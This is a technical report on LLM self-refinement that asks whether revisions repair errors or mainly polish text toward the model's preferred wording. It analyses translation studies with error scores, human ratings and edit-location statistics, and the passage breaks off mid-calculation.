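# Does self-refinement by language models correct errors or pull text toward the model's own phrasing?

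## What is self-refinement, and what are the two accounts of what it does?

Self-refinement is a way of using a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece. The model writes a text, gets it back with an instruction to improve it, and writes a new version. This often repeats for several rounds, with no training in between. People use the technique on translations, summaries, scientific prose and computer code, and the revision is often better than the first attempt.

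It is less clear what happens in the revision. The model may find errors and fix them, or it may rewrite the text into wording it would have been likely to produce anyway, which removes some errors but also changes passages that had none. In this report, the *draft* is the text to be improved, whoever wrote it, and the *refiner* is the model that revises it. In self-refinement, the refiner also wrote the draft.

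### The loop

Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook, divide the loop into three steps. First comes prediction: the model produces a draft from the user's request. Then comes feedback, which can come from a person, from a separate scoring model or, as in most work on self-refinement, from the same model under a new instruction. Last comes refinement, in which the model takes in the request, the draft and the feedback and writes a revision. That revision serves as the draft for the next round. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) puts this in compact form. With $x$ for the request, $M$ for the model, $y^{(t)}$ for the text after $t$ rounds and $f^{(t)}$ for the feedback:

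$$f^{(t)} = M(x, y^{(t-1)}), \qquad y^{(t)} = M(x, y^{(t-1)}, f^{(t)})$$

The loop ends after a set number of rounds or when the output stops improving.

The feedback step is optional. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) left it out in *Iterative Translation Refinement with Large Language Models*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a source sentence and the previous translation, asked for a better translation without any explanation, and repeated this for up to four rounds. They withheld the conversation history, so nothing in the prompt identified the draft as the model's own.

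Xiao and Zhu's book includes a worked example of self-refinement. The draft is an English translation of a Chinese passage about the Hongshan culture, and the prompt asks the model to improve its accuracy and fluency "if necessary". The revision changes "a series of discoveries" to "a series of archaeological discoveries", which restores a word the draft had dropped. It also changes "many regions across China" to "various regions across China", though it is harder to say whether this edit fixes anything.

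Both forms of the loop date from 2023. Madaan and colleagues introduced the version with feedback, which they called Self-Refine, and Chen and colleagues applied the bare version to translation. The idea of predicting first and correcting afterwards is older. Xiao and Zhu trace it to a 1992 program by Eric Brill that labelled the parts of speech in a sentence and then corrected its labels using rules.

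### Probability per token

A language model assigns a probability to every sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It does so one token at a time. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it, and the logarithm of that product is a sum:

$$\log p(y) = \sum_{i} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Long texts have low probabilities because many token probabilities are multiplied together, so researchers divide the logarithm of the product by the number of tokens. For three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the product is 0.01, its natural logarithm is about −4.6, and the average per token is about −1.5. Averages closer to zero mean more probable text, and a rise of 0.1 makes the typical token about 10% more probable.

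*What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of literary translation, uses two such averages. The *target-text score* $s(y)$ is the average log-probability that the model gives the translation without seeing the source. The *source-conditioned score* $s(y \mid x)$ is the same average when the model does see the source. A smooth sentence with the wrong meaning can have a high $s(y)$ but a low $s(y \mid x)$.

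To say that a refiner "finds" a wording probable is shorthand for a high score of this kind. It does not mean that the wording is right. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, show why the two come apart. They split the probability of a string $s$ into the probability of the message $m$ behind it and the chance that the writer put the message into words with or without an error ($g$):

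$$P(s) = \sum_{m,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

An ungrammatical sentence can therefore be more probable than a grammatical one if its message is more likely. GPT-2, a small early model, gives the faulty "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because people on Earth rarely write about several moons. Hu and colleagues tested 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese and found that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences are unrelated. The difference in probability does track human judgements of which sentence is acceptable when both sentences in a pair carry nearly the same message.

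### Errors, quality and amount of change

Translation evaluators have long distinguished accuracy from fluency. *Accuracy*, also called adequacy, is how faithfully a translation keeps the meaning of its source. *Fluency* is how well formed and natural the translation is in the target language. The distinction dates back at least to a 1966 American report, which called the two qualities fidelity and intelligibility.

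The most important scheme here is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which annotators highlight each error in a translation and label its type and severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adapted MQM for research on machine translation. In that version, a major error is a real mistake of translation or grammar and carries a penalty of 5 points. A minor error is a smaller imperfection and carries a penalty of 1 point, or 0.1 if it concerns punctuation. A neutral mark records a purely subjective opinion and carries no penalty.

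Tan and colleagues use four main types of error: accuracy, fluency, style (awkward or unnatural phrasing, wrong register) and terminology. For their automatic scores, a language model annotates the errors, and minor, major and critical errors get 1, 3 and 5 penalty points. The score is 100 minus the number of points per 1,000 tokens. A 2,000-token document with ten minor errors, four major ones and one critical one gets 27 points, or 13.5 per 1,000 tokens, so its score is 86.5.

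The *edit ratio* measures how much a refiner changed. Tan and colleagues define it as the percentage of tokens in the revision that differ from the draft. A similar measure, normalised edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. Neither measures whether a change was needed.

*Post-editing* is the correction of an existing translation, by convention with no more changes than necessary. Chen and colleagues note that human post-editors are usually told not to improve style. *Over-editing* is changing text that was already correct.

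### Repair and projection

According to the *repair account*, the refiner acts as a post-editor that locates errors, fixes them and leaves the rest of the text alone. Tan and colleagues call this "locate-and-fix", and it is what most people have in mind when they ask a model to improve something.

The error-correction account requires a model to both find errors and fix them, and a model may be able to do only one. In *RefineBench* (2025), which tests refinement against checklists, LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Meta, passed 4.7% of the time at the first turn and 4.6% at the fifth when it refined unaided. With the full checklist, it ended 43.6 points higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model from Google, gained 44.5 points from the same help. Both models could fix much of what was wrong once they knew what to look for. If later refiners correct few errors, the first explanation to check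 is that they fail to find them.

The *projection account* is the one that Tan and colleagues favour. In geometry, projecting a point onto a surface means moving it to the nearest point there. In the same way, refinement on this view moves a text toward wording that the refiner finds probable, while the draft (and the source, where the refiner sees one) holds it back from moving too far. Tan and colleagues state this in words and offer no formula for it. One way to sketch it is to suppose that the refiner turns a draft $y$ into whichever revision $y'$ makes

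$$s(y') - \lambda \, d(y', y)$$

largest, where $d$ is the distance between revision and draft and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the draft holds. A change goes through if it raises the score by more than it costs in distance. Whether the old wording was an error does not enter the formula at all.

The idea also appears outside translation, in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). In that study, GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts from a machine-learning conference ten successive times. It was prompted to leave optimal sentences alone and avoid needless synonyms. With randomness in the output switched off, the average normalised edit distance fell from 0.059 in the first round to 0.0003 in the last, and every abstract reached a version that GPT-5.5 returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. Wu and colleagues interpret this as movement toward a "model-preferred"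 region of text, but add that the model need not be optimising any explicit objective. Likewise, the formula above need not be something the model explicitly optimises.

If a text stops changing after repeated refinement, that is weak evidence for projection, though, because a model that corrected errors perfectly would also stop once no errors were left. To tell the two accounts apart, we have to look at which passages change.

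### Four kinds of passage

A passage can be wrong or right, and the refiner can assign it low or high probability. The table below illustrates the four combinations with a constructed example, the German sentence *Der Arzt kam erst am Abend* ("The doctor did not come until the evening"). The probabilities are assumed rather than measured, low for the ungrammatical and the inverted English versions and high for the other two.

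| Kind of passage | Constructed translation | Repair account | Projection account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error that the refiner finds improbable | The doctor did not arrived until the evening. | changes it | changes it |
| Error that the refiner finds probable | The doctor arrived early in the evening. | changes it | keeps it |
| Correct but unusual wording | Not before evening did the doctor come. | keeps it | changes it |
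| Correct and usual wording | The doctor did not arrive until the evening. | keeps it | keeps it |

Under both accounts, the refiner corrects "did not arrived". Under projection, it does so because the error makes the sentence much less probable and a one-word edit removes it. Hu and colleagues' result on sentence pairs is consistent with this, since among sentences with the same message, the well-formed one tends to be more probable. A refiner that only raised probability would therefore fix a good deal of bad grammar, so better fluency after refinement is not by itself evidence that the refiner located an error. Correct, ordinary sentences that are left unchanged also do little to distinguish the two accounts.

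The two accounts make different predictions about "The doctor arrived early in the evening", which is good English but a mistranslation of the German. If refinement repairs errors, the refiner should correct the sentence. On the projection account, there is little to gain from changing it, because it is already probable as English. This test has two limits. First, a refiner that works by repairing errors may still miss this one, so an uncorrected error counts against the claim that refiners repair well but does not show a pull toward probable wording. Second, the projection account's prediction depends on whether the pull is toward text that is probable as English or probable given the source. A model that uses the German source should assign this sentence a low probability as a translation, so a pull toward text that is probable given the source would also correct the mistake. The table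 follows Tan and colleagues, who describe the refiner as moving toward its preferred target-language text, with the source only as an anchor.

"Not before evening did the doctor come" is a cleaner test because its meaning and grammar are both correct. A refiner that only repairs errors should leave it unchanged, so if refiners keep replacing wording like this, they are doing something other than repair.

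The word "error" still poses a difficulty, because what counts as one depends on the specifications. W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a glossary for the scheme, defines an error as a violation of a rule of good writing or good translation "according to specifications". Under the MQM instructions reproduced in *Error Span Annotation* (2024), annotators mark a minor error where style, grammar or word choice "could be better/more natural", so they could fairly mark the inverted sentence. The refiner's replacement would then count as a repair and raise the MQM score, although projection predicts the same edit. Under Freitag and colleagues' rules, an annotator might instead treat the inversion as a matter of taste and give it no penalty. Errors of accuracy are less exposed to this problem, since saying that a doctor came late when the doctor came early is wrong under any specification.

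Both accounts can be true of the same revision. A refiner can restore a missing "archaeological" and replace "many" with "various" in the same pass. Wu and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rate ten of their abstracts on a five-point scale. After ten rounds, average clarity rose from 4.0 to 5.0 and fidelity to the technical content stayed at 5.0, but the rating for unnecessary change rose from 1.0 to 1.6. The evidence is limited to ten abstracts and one automatic judge, which may share the refiner's preferences, but it suggests that a single revision can contain both useful and needless edits.

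The question is how much of the editing each account explains. Suppose 3 of every 100 words in a draft are wrong and the refiner changes 25. Some correct words have to change along with the wrong ones, because a new verb may need a new preposition and a different word order. But for repair to explain all 25 changes, each wrong word would have to force changes to about seven correct ones.

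## Which qualities of a text improve when a model refines it?

If refinement corrects errors, it should reduce mistranslations as well as clumsy sentences. If it instead pulls text toward the model's own phrasing, fluency and style should improve most and accuracy only a little. Testing this requires separate scores for each quality before and after refinement, which Tan and colleagues provide for nine models and seven language pairs.

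### How the experiment worked

The texts are long stories from WMT24, the 2024 round of a yearly machine translation competition. The seven language pairs are English into Czech, German, Spanish, Japanese, Russian and Chinese, and Japanese into Chinese. The models are DeepSeek-V3, five of Alibaba's Qwen models, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The newest, GPT-5.2, dates from December 2025. In names like Qwen2.5-14B, the last number is the model's size in billions of parameters.

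Each model translated the documents and then refined its own translations for up to four rounds, with randomness in the output switched off. Tan and colleagues varied how much text the model translated or refined at a time: a segment (usually one sentence of 20 to 50 words), a paragraph (about 200 words) or a document (about 2,000 words). Even when a model refined a single sentence, the prompt normally included the full source and the full current translation. Most models produced their best drafts when they translated whole documents. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for these whole-document drafts after four rounds of sentence-by-sentence refinement.

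They also compared five kinds of prompt:

- The general prompt asks for a version that is faithful to the source, natural, fluent and consistent with its context.
- The evaluate-first prompt has the model list the draft's errors by MQM category and then revise.
- The error-specific prompts name one type of error, either accuracy or fluency, and tell the model to fix only that and leave the rest unchanged.
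- The source-free prompt shows the model the translation alone and asks for more natural and fluent text.
- The step-by-step prompts have the model research the source, write a new draft, refine it and proofread it.

The automatic scores come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, which marked errors in each translation without a human translation for comparison. It followed a procedure for long texts from *Same evaluation, more tokens* (Domhan and Zhu, 2025). The model is given the whole document but marks errors in one sentence at a time, because language models tend to miss errors when they evaluate a long passage all at once.

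The score, as defined earlier, is 100 minus the penalty points per 1,000 tokens, so one point equals one minor error per 1,000 tokens. Tan and colleagues calculated it for all errors together, then separately for accuracy, for fluency, and for style and terminology combined. They sorted the errors by keyword, so an error can count in two categories or in none. For most results, though, the penalties in the three categories roughly add up to the total. DeepSeek-V3's drafts lost 4.3 points for accuracy, 6.6 for fluency and 3.4 for style and terminology, a total of 14.3, which matches their overall score of 85.7.

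### Automatic scores

Refining with the general prompt raised DeepSeek-V3's overall score by 3.6 points. Fluency rose by 2.6 and style and terminology by 1.2, while accuracy fell by 0.2. These gains removed about 40% of the penalty for fluency errors and about a third of the penalty for style and terminology. When Tan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 refine 16 different drafts of each document, fluency again improved clearly while accuracy changed little.

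The other models mostly show the same pattern. In a chart of all nine, fluency rises for every model, by 0.8 to 5.7 points. Accuracy falls for five models, by at most 1.0, and rises for four, by at most 2.1. Only the broad pattern is safe to rely on, because the chart does not quite match the paper's detailed tables. For Qwen2.5-14B, the fluency gain is 1.3 in the chart and −0.1 in the table.

The automatic score also fluctuates for no obvious reason. When GPT-4o refined whole documents, its revisions differed from the draft in about 1.2% of tokens in every round, yet the score changed by −0.9, +0.7, −0.8 and −0.2 points relative to the draft. A change of less than a point in one model therefore means little, and DeepSeek-V3's loss of 0.2 points in accuracy is best treated as no change.

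### Human ratings

Tan and colleagues then had professional translators mark errors in the output of four of the models. The translators checked every story in all seven language pairs, more than a million translated words. They saw each source passage with four or five translations in random order, and did not know which system had produced which. They highlighted the errors, labelled their type and severity, and then rated each translation as a whole from 0 to 100.

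The table gives the draft's score and, in brackets, the change after refinement with the general prompt.

| Refiner | All errors | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology | Overall impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.1 (+12.2) | 58.8 (+3.0) | 84.4 (+4.5) | 76.4 (+3.7) | 69.3 (+3.7) |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.8 (+4.4) | 73.8 (−2.3) | 88.8 (+2.2) | 79.7 (+4.6) | 75.5 (+1.3) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.6 (+7.8) | 72.9 (−0.6) | 91.4 (+1.6) | 81.7 (+6.6) | 78.4 (+3.1) |
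| GPT-5.2 | 44.8 (+5.6) | 77.5 (−1.2) | 92.0 (+0.7) | 75.6 (+6.5) | 77.5 (+2.0) |

Refinement helped all four models overall. For the three with the better drafts, the translators found that accuracy fell and that most of the gain was in style and terminology. The automatic judge had put most of the gain under fluency. Different labels probably explain part of this disagreement, because the translators' instructions counted wrong register as a style error and the automatic judge's counted it as a fluency error. Because style and terminology are grouped together, it is also impossible to tell how much of the gain came from better terminology, which can affect meaning, and how much from smoother phrasing.

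These figures have no margins of error, so DeepSeek-V3's loss of 0.6 could be due to chance. But according to both the automatic judge and the translators, accuracy rose for GPT-OSS-120B and fell for the other three models.

In a second, smaller study, professional translators directly compared DeepSeek-V3's drafts with its revisions after four rounds. The passages were 200 to 300 words long, translated from English into German or Spanish. For each quality, the translators chose the better version or rated the two equal. The published counts imply 102 comparisons per quality.

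| Quality | Draft better | Tie | Revision better | Revision better, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 15.7% | 34.3% | 50.0% | 76.1% |
| Fluency | 2.0% | 21.6% | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| Style and terminology | 4.9% | 29.4% | 65.7% | 93.1% |

Tan and colleagues write in their introduction that 98% prefer refinement for fluency, but that figure excludes ties. With ties included, the refined text still won 76.5% of the 102 comparisons, and the draft won only 2.

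The accuracy result is harder to interpret. Half of the comparisons favoured the revision, but the translators who marked individual errors found DeepSeek-V3's accuracy slightly worse after refinement. The results also differ sharply by language. Excluding ties, the revision won 14 of 27 comparisons in German, about what chance would give, and 37 of 40 in Spanish.

DeepSeek-V3 may have corrected more mistranslations in Spanish, or the Spanish raters may have found the revision more pleasant to read and therefore rated it more accurate too. The German raters seem to have judged the two qualities separately, since they preferred the revision's fluency in 32 of 33 decided cases but split evenly on accuracy. Two languages with about 50 comparisons each are too few to settle which explanation is right. The error marking is better evidence on accuracy because it covers more text and requires raters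 to point to the wrong words, which makes it harder to rate a translation as accurate just because it reads well.

### What happens when the prompt changes

The prompts also serve as experiments, because each one either withholds something from the refiner or gives it a different goal. The table shows the change in the automatic accuracy score, followed by the change in fluency, for the six models with full results.

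| Refiner | General | Evaluate first | Accuracy errors only | Without the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.2 / +2.6 | +0.3 / +2.5 | +1.0 / +1.3 | −3.8 / +2.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.4 / +2.6 | +0.6 / +3.2 | +0.7 / +2.3 | −2.9 / +3.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +2.8 / +1.7 | +2.4 / −0.4 | +3.4 / +0.6 | −8.1 / +2.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.6 / +2.4 | +1.1 / +3.3 | +1.6 / +0.3 | −6.3 / +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0 / +5.1 | +1.5 / +2.3 | +2.1 / +0.4 | −7.7 / +7.0 |
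| Qwen2.5-14B | +1.1 / −0.1 | +1.0 / −0.6 | +1.4 / −2.6 | −12.4 / +2.3 |

Without the source, DeepSeek-V3 kept most of its fluency gain but lost 3.8 points of accuracy. Four of the other five models gained more fluency without the source than with it, and all of them lost accuracy. The loss tends to grow over the rounds. Qwen2.5-14B had lost 5.6 points of accuracy after one round and 12.4 after four. Tan and colleagues write that they told the models not to change the meaning, but the prompt in their appendix contains no such instruction, so the prompt's wording may explain some of the loss.

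The fluency gain does not depend on the source. This fits the projection account but does not rule out repair, because a reader can also spot bad grammar and awkward phrasing without the source. The accuracy column shows that seeing the source at least lets a refiner avoid most of the damage it would otherwise do to the meaning. For GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy differs by nearly 11 points between the two prompts.

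When the prompt asked only for accuracy corrections, all six models made the text more accurate, and each improved accuracy more than it did with the general prompt. Some of the differences are small enough to be noise, but six differences in the same direction are unlikely to come from noise alone. Refiners can therefore repair some errors of meaning that they leave alone when asked simply to improve the text.

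They do not repair many, though. DeepSeek-V3's revisions regained only 1.0 of the 4.3 points that its drafts had lost for accuracy. The same revisions raised fluency by 1.3 points, even though the prompt was to change only the accuracy errors. Some gain in fluency is natural, because replacing a mistranslated phrase can also remove an awkward one, but it is strange that fluency improved more than accuracy.

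The opposite prompt, which asked only for fluency corrections, gave less consistent results. DeepSeek-V3 gained 1.6 points of fluency and 0.2 of accuracy, as intended. Qwen2.5-14B gained 3.8 points of accuracy and lost 5.1 of fluency. The smaller models may follow such narrow instructions poorly, or the automatic judge may classify errors less reliably when a text has many of them.

The evaluate-first prompt most closely matches the repair account, because the model has to find errors before it changes anything. The paper's figures for DeepSeek-V3 with this prompt conflict. A summary table and a detailed table both give an overall gain of 3.5, but the summary table lists −0.4 for accuracy, +1.5 for fluency and +0.4 for style and terminology, while the detailed table lists +0.3, +2.5 and +0.7. The detailed figures are more likely to be right, since they add up to 3.5 and match the scores printed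 beside them, while the summary figures add up to only 1.5. If the detailed figures are right, accuracy rose slightly instead of falling.

The human ratings show the same pattern. For all four models, accuracy was better with the evaluate-first prompt than with the general one. GPT-OSS-120B gained 4.4 points instead of 3.0, and the other three lost 0.4 to 1.5 points instead of 0.6 to 2.3. Listing the errors first seems to shift the edits somewhat toward meaning, but accuracy still fell for three of the four models.

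Tan and colleagues recommend the general prompt as the most reliable, and the translators' overall scores support this recommendation for all four models. The automatic scores do not always support it. With Qwen3-32B, for example, the evaluate-first prompt raised the overall automatic score by 6.9 points, while the general prompt raised it by 3.4.

The translators rated the output of the step-by-step prompts lowest, at 1.5 to 7.2 points below the original draft. The procedure discards that draft and writes a new one, so these scores don't cleanly measure refinement. The refinement step alone, which asks for better fluency, changed the automatic accuracy score by at most 0.6 points in each of the eight models with published results.

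### How much text changes

Models generally rewrite much more when they refine a text sentence by sentence than when they refine the whole document at once. After four rounds of sentence-by-sentence refinement, between 22% and 43% of the tokens differed from the draft. When the same models refined whole documents, six of the nine changed less than 6% of the tokens, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B changed about 1%. Tan and colleagues mention GPT-OSS-120B (23%) as the exception, but in their figures GPT-5.2 (25.5%) and Qwen3-235B (18.6%) also changed much more than the other six.

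They do not explain the difference. One likely reason is that the sentence-level prompt is an instruction to refine one particular sentence, with no mention that the model may return it unchanged. A model that receives this request for every sentence in a story will probably change most of them. With a whole document, it can comply by changing a few sentences and copying the rest.

More rewriting did not always mean more improvement:

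| Refiner | Sentence by sentence: tokens changed | Gain | Whole document: tokens changed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.6% | +5.8 | 23.0% | +8.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.9% | +2.6 | 18.6% | +4.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.5% | +2.0 | 25.5% | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.6% | +3.6 | 1.6% | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26.5% | +7.0 | 5.7% | +2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 22.4% | +1.9 | 1.2% | −0.2 |

The three models that edited whole documents freely gained at least as much from doing so as from refining sentence by sentence, and they made fewer changes. For the other six, including the three not shown, refining sentence by sentence worked better. Refining by paragraph sometimes worked best. Qwen3-32B gained 6.2 points when it worked on paragraphs and changed 15% of the tokens, compared with 3.5 points when it worked on sentences and changed 39%.

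Much of DeepSeek-V3's rewriting may be unnecessary. It changed about 16 tokens per 1,000 and gained 1.6 points when refining whole documents, compared with nearly 300 tokens per 1,000 and 3.6 points when refining individual sentences. The roughly 280 extra changes per 1,000 tokens brought a net improvement worth two minor errors. The score fluctuates enough to make the 1.6-point gain uncertain, but the number of extra changes is large relative to the extra improvement.

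This comparison may be unfair to the refiner, because the automatic judge probably missed many errors. The translators deducted 54 points from DeepSeek-V3's drafts, while the judge deducted only 14. If both scores use the same formula, which the paper does not state, a typical 1,000 tokens contained much more to correct than the automatic score suggests, and 300 changed tokens seem less excessive. But by the translators' scoring, those changes recovered a net of only 7.8 of the 54 points. Either many edits did not touch an error, or the refiner introduced new errors while removing old ones. Determining which happened requires checking where the edits fall.

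### Is this polishing or repair?

Tan and colleagues conclude that refinement works mainly as "target-side polishing rather than reliable meaning repair". This is a fair description of the stronger models' scores, but the weak accuracy results have several other possible explanations, some better supported than others.

Refinement did not improve accuracy, although there was probably room to improve it. DeepSeek-V3's drafts scored 95.7 for accuracy on the automatic scale, which looks close to perfect, but their score for style and terminology was even higher, at 96.6, and still rose by 1.2. The translators scored the drafts' accuracy at only 72.9, so errors of meaning were the largest category of error, and refinement did not reduce them.

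A second possibility is that a translation cannot become more natural without becoming less accurate. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) argues this mathematically. Let $A(N)$ be the best accuracy that any translation system can reach while its output is at least as natural as $N$. Raising $N$ rules out some systems and adds none, so $A(N)$ cannot rise. The paper argues that in nearly all practical cases it falls at some point. A system on the curve $A(N)$ has to give up accuracy to become more natural, but a system below the curve can improve both.

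This would explain why GPT-OSS-120B, which had by far the worst drafts, improved on every quality while the three stronger models lost accuracy. However, the stronger models do not seem to have reached the trade-off curve. With the accuracy-only prompt, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B improved in both accuracy and fluency, at least according to the automatic judge. Since they could improve both, the trade-off did not force them to lose accuracy under the general prompt.

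The automatic judge is another possible source of error, since it is a language model and may give higher scores to the kind of prose that language models write. It comes from a different company than the nine refiners, so it did not score its own output, but models from different companies can still have similar biases. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can favour particular styles and overlook omissions. To check for omissions, they compared the length of each translation with its source and found none that was suspiciously short or long. The translators' ratings are a better safeguard. They confirm that the text became easier to read and that accuracy did not improve for three of the four models.

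A similar pattern appears outside refinement. *StalePO* (2026) describes a method that trains a translation model on human corrections left over from earlier translation work. A Claude model and professional translators who checked 2,000 English–Hindi segments both found that the largest gains were again in style and fluency and that accuracy fell slightly. Their agreement makes it less likely that the pattern is an artefact of one judge. But the pattern is weak evidence for projection in particular, since a quite different way of improving translations can produce it.

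GPT-OSS-120B is an exception to the polishing account. The translators scored its accuracy 3.0 points higher after refinement, and the automatic judge's detailed scores also rose more for accuracy than for fluency (+2.8 against +1.7). Its drafts had the most errors of meaning, with an accuracy score of 58.8, so the refiner may have had more obvious mistakes to correct. But a low starting score does not guarantee improvement, since Qwen3-32B lost 0.6 points even though its drafts had almost the same automatic accuracy score as GPT-OSS-120B's (91.2 against 91.3).

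### Unnatural wording can be an error too

In translation, polishing often fixes real errors, which also weakens the contrast between polishing and repair. *Translationese* is text that follows the wording or sentence structure of the source so closely that it sounds unnatural. It can have the right meaning and still be a bad translation. The translators in the study by Tan and colleagues were told to mark interference from the source language as a style error, so the gains in style probably include some repairs of translationese.

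*Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how far refinement reduces unnatural phrasing in translations. Several models translated 200 English documents into Chinese and 100 German documents into English. The documents came from news sites, discussion forums, Wikipedia and scientific papers. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the study compared three prompts. The first asked for a translation. The second asked for a translation that was fluent, accurate and typical of the target language in expression and style. The third gave the model its own first translation and asked it to polish the text to the same standard. Three expert translators, who did not know which model or prompt had produced each text, highlighted every unnatural phrase or sentence structure.

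Li and colleagues counted a document as clearly over-literal if more than 20% of its text was highlighted. By this measure, polishing reduced GPT-4's share of over-literal documents from 43% to 25%. Asking for natural style during translation did not reliably help, and in one comparison the share rose from 50% to 53%. The models could evidently produce more natural wording, but they did so more consistently when revising a draft. Li and colleagues blame the over-literal translations on the examples that developers use to train models to translate, many of which are also over-literal.

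The improvement is smaller when measured by the share of text highlighted as unnatural rather than by the number of documents over the threshold. On average, that share fell from 20% to 14% in GPT-4's Chinese translations, but only from 21% to 19% in its English ones. Because the average draft was so close to the 20% threshold, a modest improvement moved many documents across it. The style request alone lowered the Chinese share to 17%, half of the full reduction. These figures measure only unnatural wording, so they don't show whether polishing affected accuracy.

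Some of the corrections are clearly worthwhile. In one example from Li and colleagues, a model translated the German phrase *mehr Lebensqualität zu gewinnen* as "gain more quality of life". The refined version is "improve the quality of life", which is what an English writer would normally say. Another of their examples is more doubtful. The first translation was "However, at high temperatures this hardness did diminish somewhat", and the refined version moves "at high temperatures" to the end. Both versions are correct English and mean the same thing, so whether the edit counts as a repair depends on the annotators, as with the inverted sentence about the doctor.

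## Do the edits fall on doubtful or wrong words?

Quality scores cannot show whether a refiner changes the words that need changing. A refiner that corrects errors should mostly edit wrong words. Tan and colleagues tested this indirectly by checking whether the words DeepSeek-V3 changed were the ones it had generated with the least confidence in the draft.

### The edit-location test

The test has four steps:

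1. DeepSeek-V3 translates a document, and the researchers record the probability of every token it writes. They also record the entropy at each step, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it.
2. They convert tokens into words by giving each word the lowest probability among its pieces. A word made of two pieces with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.3.
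3. They compare the draft with the revision word by word and mark each word of the draft as kept or changed.
4. They measure how well low confidence predicts change, using a statistic called ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve).

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen changed word had lower confidence than a randomly chosen kept word, with ties counting as half. Suppose a refiner changed two words, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6, and kept three, with probabilities 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. The word at 0.2 is below all three kept words and the word at 0.6 is below two, so the changed word is lower in five of the six pairs and the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 1 means that every changed word had lower confidence than every kept word, while 0.5 means that confidence predicts edits no better than chance.

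Tan and colleagues applied the test to 43,631 words in seven language pairs, of which DeepSeek-V3 changed 21.2% on average. The average AUC was 0.503 for probability and 0.504 for entropy. The AUC for probability ranged from 0.485 (English into Russian) to 0.518 (English into German). With samples of this size, chance would typically move the figure for one language pair by about 0.01 in either direction, so these values are hard to tell from 0.5. Tan and colleagues published figures only for DeepSeek-V3, but say they found the same pattern for all their models.

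They conclude that refinement rewrites text broadly, unlike the locate-and-fix editing associated with human post-editors. The result shows that DeepSeek-V3 did not return to the words it had generated with low confidence. Whether it also shows that DeepSeek-V3 passed over its errors depends on how often low-confidence words are wrong.

### Low confidence is a weak sign of error

Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, measured how well token probability separates wrong tokens from correct ones in translations by two models from 2024, Aya23 and Llama3-70B. The models had translated from English into five languages, and human annotators had marked the errors. The paper uses the same statistic, AUC, that Tan and colleagues calculated for changed and kept words. The average AUC was 0.60 for Aya23 and 0.59 for Llama3-70B, and the lowest value for a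 single language was 0.53.

An example from Tan and colleagues shows why the link is so loose. Aya23 or Llama3-70B (the paper does not specify which) translated the mock-archaic "Plougheth mine feeldes" into Russian as *Мои поля орошаются*, "My fields are being irrigated". The last word is wrong. Its first piece had a probability of only 0.17, but its other three pieces were all at about 0.9. The correct opening word, "my", had the lowest probability in the sentence, 0.09. If we reduce the pieces to words as they did, the model is less certain of the wrong word than of one of the two correct words and more certain of it than of the other, which gives an AUC of exactly 0.5.

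A correct word can have a low probability because most sentences have several good translations, which share the probability. If a model divides its probability evenly among four acceptable synonyms, each gets at most 0.25. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (2026) calls this underconfidence caused by ambiguity. The effect is probably strong in fiction, where a translator has more freedom than in a manual.

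People are somewhat more likely to edit words to which a translation system gave low probability. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) measured this with average precision, a score whose chance level equals the share of words edited. In one dataset, where professional post-editors had corrected an older system's translations into Italian and Dutch, chance was 0.17 and low token probability scored 0.23. One professional's edits predicted the others' with an average score of only 0.28, so the editors agreed only loosely on which words to change. Low probability achieved roughly half the improvement over chance that another editor's edits did. DeepSeek-V3's edits show no such link to low probability, although the comparison is rough because the systems, texts and statistics all differ.

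We can estimate how much repair could hide behind an AUC of 0.503. Suppose that 3 words in every 100 are wrong and that the refiner corrects all of them while changing 18 other words at random. If wrong words can be told from correct ones with an AUC of 0.60, the expected AUC for changed words is

$$\tfrac{3}{21} \times 0.60 + \tfrac{18}{21} \times 0.50 \approx 0.514$$

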